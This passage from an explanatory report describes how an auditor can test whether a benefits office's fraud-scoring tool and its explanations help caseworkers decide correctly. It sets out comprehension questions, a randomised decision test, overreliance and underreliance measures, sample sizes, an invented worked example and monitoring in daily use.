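The mark is easy to apply but not very precise. If only 70% of all patients could answer a question, the question would still pass about one time in four. If 90% could answer each of six questions, the leaflet would fail at least one about one time in four, assuming the results are independent. A narrow pass or fail is therefore worth checking with a second group of participants.

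The American approach to medical devices relies more on finding causes. The FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a 2016 version. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the update did not fundamentally change what the agency expects from tests with users.

In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. It cites a study of one computer program in which samples of 15 people found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. Manufacturers' employees may take part only in rare cases. Participants get the same training as real users would, then take a break of an hour to several days before the test, because people forget.

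The FDA sets no numerical pass mark. Observers record errors and "close calls", where someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time, and then ask participants what happened. In the guidance's invented example, three people start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and so do two others who made no error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and the error does not recur in a new test.

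The benefits office can use both methods. If 18 of 20 caseworkers explain "69%" correctly and two take it as proof of fraud, the screen passes under the leaflet rule. The interviewer should still ask those two what gave them that idea, because either of them may handle the next applicant's case.

### Six questions for the caseworker

Suppose the provider has calibrated the tool, so that about 69 in 100 applications with a score of 69% need a correction. The test file has a score of 69%, a missing payslip and two different account numbers. The screen shows the office's 30% rule and the table of changes that would lower the score.

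| Question | A correct answer | A wrong answer to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| How would you explain the 69% to a new colleague? | About 69 in 100 applications with this score needed a correction, including honest mistakes. | "He's probably cheating." |
| The next file says 35%. What happens to it, and why? | It goes for a check, because the office checks everything from 30% up. | "We pay, because it's under half." |
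| The applicant sends the payslip today and nothing else changes. What do you do? | Enter it and run the file again. If the wage matches the form, the score should fall to about 25% and the office can pay. | "Refer it anyway, because the accounts still differ." |
| He phones to ask why you haven't paid yet. What do you tell him? | The account numbers differ and a payslip is missing; he can send the payslip or correct the account; a member of staff decides. | "The computer flagged you." |
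| You find that the account in the letter is an old one he has closed. The screen still says "refer". What now? | Correct the entry, run the file again, and override the advice if it is still wrong. | "I can't go against the score." |
| Nine of your ten referrals this week came with letters from the same debt-advice charity. What do you make of that? | The tool may be at fault, so tell the manager who can suspend it. | "Their clients must be riskier." |

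A full test would add questions about the tool's known weaknesses and what the explanation leaves out. Sherwood, an assessor at the Swedish medicines agency, advises in the slides *User test* against questions that people can answer with yes or no, or with "talk to your doctor". In the office, the equivalent would be "ask my manager", so the interviewer should follow that answer with "and what would you tell them?"

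Suppose 20 caseworkers answer six questions, and the number of correct answers to each is 18, 12, 18, 17, 17 and 18. Overall, 83% of the answers are correct, but the screen fails because only 12 caseworkers understood the 35% file. The provider might move the 30% rule next to the score and test the new screen on people who haven't seen the old one.

### Setting up the decision test

A caseworker may answer all six questions correctly in a quiet room and still follow wrong advice when busy. The decision test therefore measures what caseworkers do when they have many files to work through.

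The participants should be caseworkers who use the tool or soon will, including new staff and people who dislike computers. Anyone who helped design the screen should not take part. The assessor randomly assigns each person one version of the screen, with experienced and new staff spread evenly across the versions.

**The files** come from closed cases. For referrals, the completed check shows the right answer. For applications the office paid, the answer has to come from a random sample that the office investigated afterwards. Two experienced caseworkers then review each answer without seeing the tool's advice, and the auditor drops any file on which they disagree.

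Some of the files should contain wrong advice. The tool's real mistakes are the best source, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. The mistakes should include both needless referrals and irregular applications that the tool recommended paying. The provider must generate the explanations with the real software, since an explanation written by hand for a wrong recommendation could be more or less convincing than the tool's own.

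**Working conditions** in the test should match those in the office. If caseworkers normally have four minutes per file, participants should too. They also need their usual ways of checking when they have doubts, or the test will underrate an explanation that prompts people to check. For example, a "phone the applicant" button could return a prepared answer after a minute.

Each person sees one of three versions of the screen:

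- **Score only:** "Refer, 69%" and the office's 30% rule
- **Technical explanation:** the same, plus the provider's list of SHAP values
- **Rewritten explanation:** the same as the score-only version, plus the table of what the caseworker can ask for and what would follow

An optional fourth version adds an empty explanation, such as "The system compared this application with earlier ones and reached this result." This sentence is true of every file, so it doesn't help anyone judge a particular one. If it changes decisions as much as the rewritten explanation does, the content of the rewritten explanation isn't causing the change.

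Earlier research gives some reason to include this version. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), written explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence but not accuracy, and a control with empty text indicated that the presence of text was enough to raise confidence. That study used language models as judges in place of human readers, so it is only weak evidence about people. An office with few caseworkers can leave out the fourth version.

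### Three measures

The auditor calculates three shares for each version:

Overreliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

Underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Team accuracy = correct final decisions / all decisions

Holding a file to ask for a document counts as not following the advice, so the auditor should leave out files where holding and following the advice would both be reasonable. The auditor needs to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because a caseworker who held every file would have an overreliance of 0% and an underreliance of 100%.

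*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It distinguishes error detection from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people also trust correct outputs. Ideally, synergy leads to complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. The auditor can test error detection by measuring overreliance, but testing for synergy requires all three measures and a few files that caseworkers decide without advice.

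A known weakness of the overreliance formula is that it counts mistakes people would have made without the AI. Suppose a caseworker follows 6 of 12 wrong recommendations, but would have made the same mistake unaided on four of those six. The formula gives 50%, although the advice changed a correct judgement only twice. Raees and Papangelis report that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed use a newer measure, which counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. The caseworker first disagreed on 8 files and switched to the AI's answer on 2 of them, so this measure gives 25%.

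The newer measure requires people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. But deciding first can change how people treat advice. If the office's software shows the recommendation immediately, the test should too, and then only the simpler formula can be used. A wrong decision harms the applicant whether the tool caused the mistake or failed to prevent it.

### How many people the test needs

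Suppose caseworkers follow 50% of wrong recommendations when they see only the score, and the provider says its explanation cuts this to 30%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The standard formula for the number of decisions per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 decisions on files with wrong advice.

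The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but a trusting caseworker will follow many wrong recommendations and a sceptical one few. Twelve decisions by one person therefore contain less information than 12 decisions by 12 people. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees, and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.1. The test then needs about 191 decisions from 16 people per version.

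| Fall in overreliance | Correlation | Decisions per version | People per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.1 | 191 | 16 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.3 | 391 | 33 |
| 50% to 40% | 0.1 | 809 | 68 |

The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot, and a wrong guess can double the number of people needed. The calculation also covers only one comparison, which the auditor has to name in advance, in this case the rewritten explanation against the score alone. The auditor would need 20 people per version to also test the technical explanation against the score alone with the same overall risk of a false alarm.

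If all participants saw the same 12 wrong recommendations, the result might apply only to those files. It is better to draw each person's 12 from a larger pool and use the pool equally for all versions.

Testing three versions with 16 caseworkers each requires 48 caseworkers. If each decides 60 files with advice and ten without, at four minutes per file, the test takes 224 working hours. Online studies are far cheaper, which is why so much research relies on crowd workers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) recruited 200 people through the platform Prolific for £3 each, or £600 in total.

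Few towns have 48 caseworkers available, so the provider is better placed to run the test across several customers. A town can then check whether the result holds for its own caseworkers. If eight caseworkers each reviewed 12 wrong recommendations and their overreliance was 30%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 43%. That interval is wide, but it would exclude the 50% overreliance found when caseworkers saw only the score.

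Smaller tests are common and often uninformative. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies that each had 16 or fewer participants in total. It describes these samples as too small for meaningful conclusions and recommends thorough interviews instead when there are so few participants.

### An invented result and a verdict

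Before the test, the auditor writes down three pass marks for the rewritten explanation:

- Overreliance is lower than with the score alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
- Underreliance is at most 2 percentage points higher than with the score alone.
- Team accuracy is higher than that of the tool alone and of caseworkers alone.

The 2-point limit is based on how often the tool's advice is right or wrong in daily work. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of 100 files. A fall in overreliance from 50% to 30% would then prevent two wrong decisions. Each extra point of underreliance would add 0.9 wrong decisions among the 90 files with right advice, so a rise of 2.2 points would cancel the benefit. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* used a 10-point margin for its accuracy comparisons. In the benefits office, a 10-point rise in underreliance would cause nine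 wrong decisions, compared with the two prevented.

The criteria for passing exclude user satisfaction. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared people who got no explanation, an empty one or an actionable one, with about 30 people in each group, and found no significant difference in satisfaction.

In the test, 12 of each person's 60 recommendations are wrong. These are the invented results:

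| | Score only | Technical explanation | Rewritten explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed | 96 of 192 (50%) | 104 of 192 (54%) | 58 of 192 (30%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 38 of 768 (5%) | 31 of 768 (4%) | 46 of 768 (6%) |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 86% | 89% |

The tool alone is right on 80% of these files, and caseworkers are right on 78% of the files they decide without advice.

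The rewritten explanation meets all three marks. It lowers overreliance by 20 points, but the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points, so the benefit could be much smaller. Underreliance rises by 1 point, which is within the limit, but the interval runs from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the test can't rule out that caseworkers reject enough good advice to cancel the benefit. Ruling that out would take well over 100 caseworkers per version, even if the true difference were zero.

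The technical explanation shows no benefit. Caseworkers who saw it followed slightly more advice of both kinds, but the differences could be due to chance.

The auditor concludes that the provider should remove the SHAP list from the caseworker's screen and may introduce the rewritten explanation for six months. During that time, the office has to check a sample of overrides to see whether caseworkers rejected good advice.

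The auditor should also convert the results to the tool's normal error rate, because the test contained twice as many wrong recommendations as daily work. If 10 in 100 recommendations are wrong, team accuracy would be 90.5% with the score alone and 91.6% with the rewritten explanation. That is about one more correct decision per 100 files, or about 100 a year in a town with 10,000 applications a year. The technical explanation would reach 91.0%, slightly better than the score alone, even though caseworkers caught fewer mistakes with it. An auditor who looked only at team accuracy could therefore approve the technical explanation.

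### How the test itself can go wrong

Too many planted errors make participants suspicious. In the example, one recommendation in five is wrong, and people who notice this will check more than they would at work, so the test will understate overreliance. The auditor can compare each person's first 20 files with their last 20. If people reject more advice in the last 20, they have probably noticed the planted errors. With a more realistic error rate of one in ten, each person would have to review 120 files, which takes eight hours.

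People also work more carefully when they know someone is watching. The auditor can check for this by comparing the time participants spend on each file with the office's logs. If they look at each explanation for twice as long as they do at work, the results overstate how careful the office is. The auditor can reduce this problem by adding a few invented applications to ordinary work, provided that staff know this happens from time to time and no real applicant has to wait longer.

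Expectations can distort the comparison too. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews studies in which people's knowledge or expectations of a system influenced how they rated it. The assessor should therefore give all participants the same introduction, without calling any version "improved".

Testing with stand-ins instead of caseworkers is the most tempting shortcut. The provider's engineers are available and cost nothing extra, but they already know what a SHAP value is and have never had to explain a refusal to an applicant. Researchers take shortcuts too. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers that do so at 0.7%, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

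A provider might also offer results from language models playing caseworkers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two comparisons in which effects found with language models had correlations of about 0.85 and 0.5 with those found with people, but the models overestimated the size of the effects. An auditor who used such results to set the size of a test would recruit too few people. If a model predicted a fall from 50% to 30% and the real fall was to 40%, the test would have 16 people per version instead of the 68 it needed. Simulated readers can help a provider find confusing sentences before a test with people, but they can't replace that test.

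### What to require after a fail

After a failed test, providers usually offer more training. The FDA doesn't accept more training or a rewritten manual without new data showing that the change reduces the risk. An auditor can apply the same rule, because a provider can promise training for almost any fault in a screen.

The right remedy depends on what failed:

| What the test found | What to require |
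|---|---|
| Caseworkers misunderstand the screen | New wording or layout, and a comprehension test with new people |
| They understand it but still follow wrong advice | An easier way to check the facts, or more time per file; new wording alone is unlikely to help |
| They reject too much right advice | A review of warnings and of the calibration, since a tool that cries wolf teaches people to ignore it |
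| The explanation makes no difference | Removal from the caseworker's screen, unless it helps with letters to applicants |
| Caseworkers decide better without the tool | Suspension of the tool |

Interviews show which cause applies. If caseworkers say that overriding the tool takes too many approvals, the town has to change its own procedure.

The provider should report every test it runs, including the failed ones. An explanation with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing to reduce overreliance in a single test, and about a 12% chance of appearing to do so in at least one of five.

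### When to test again

Langer and colleagues treated when to retest as an unsolved problem, and the abstract of a later version, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, still lists it among the complications. The rules for leaflets and devices suggest retesting after particular changes instead of at fixed intervals. A leaflet generally needs a new consultation when its content changes significantly. For a device, Fiala and Maiorana list changes to the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling as reasons to consider a new test, which may cover only the affected tasks.

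One of their examples does not apply well to explanations. In it, a manufacturer changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged, so the FDA expects no new data from users. If the benefits provider retrained its model, the screen would also look the same, but the percentages might no longer match the outcomes, and the tool might make new kinds of mistakes that caseworkers have not learned to spot.

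| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout | The comprehension questions it affects |
| New threshold | The question about the 35% file, with its numbers updated |
| Retrained model, same screen | The technical checks, and a small decision test if the tool now makes different mistakes |
| New group of users | The comprehension test with that group |
| Much less time per file | The decision test |
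| A new type of explanation | Both tests |

Leaflet assessors also accept "bridging", where a company relies on an earlier test of a leaflet with the same text and layout. A town could similarly use another town's results if the screen, threshold and workload are the same. Sherwood is sceptical of companies that piece together three or more earlier tests, since the parts still have to fit together. The slides also reject a product's long time on the market as an argument, because people who haven't complained are not necessarily satisfied.

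### What to track in daily use

Monitoring can reveal problems that a test of a few hours misses. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. In the benefits office, the caseworker handles real-time oversight. The town has to assign systemic oversight to someone else, because no caseworker sees enough files to notice that the tool is slowly getting worse.

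| What to track | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Overrides, separately for "refer" and "pay" advice | Whether caseworkers still disagree with the tool, and in which direction |
| Results of completed checks, by score | Referrals that were not needed, and percentages that no longer match outcomes |
| A random sample of applications paid without a check | Irregularities that both the tool and the caseworker missed |
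| A random sample of overrides, decided again by a colleague who can't see the advice | Good advice that caseworkers rejected |
| Invented files with known wrong advice | Overreliance |
| Successful appeals and complaints, by group of applicants | Mistakes that affect some people more than others |

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and to misread. Suppose caseworkers override 3 of 100 recommendations, and 10 of 100 are wrong in the samples. Even if all three overrides were justified, caseworkers followed at least seven of the ten wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of at least 70%. A manager who saw only the 3% override rate might conclude that the tool is rarely wrong.

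A low override rate can also mean that the tool has improved, and invented files help tell the difference. If 20 caseworkers each get one such file a week, the office has 240 decisions after 12 weeks. With the same correlation as before, an observed overreliance rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 8 points. The office can therefore decide in advance that a result above 40% leads to a new decision test. It should use these files to judge the screen and the workload, not individual staff, because 12 decisions are too few to assess one person fairly.

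Caseworkers should also record a reason for each override, which takes one click if the screen offers a short list such as "document received", "data entered wrongly" and "advice makes no sense". If "data entered wrongly" accounts for most overrides, the office should fix its form. If many caseworkers choose "advice makes no sense" for letters from the same charity, the manager should suspend the tool while an engineer investigates.
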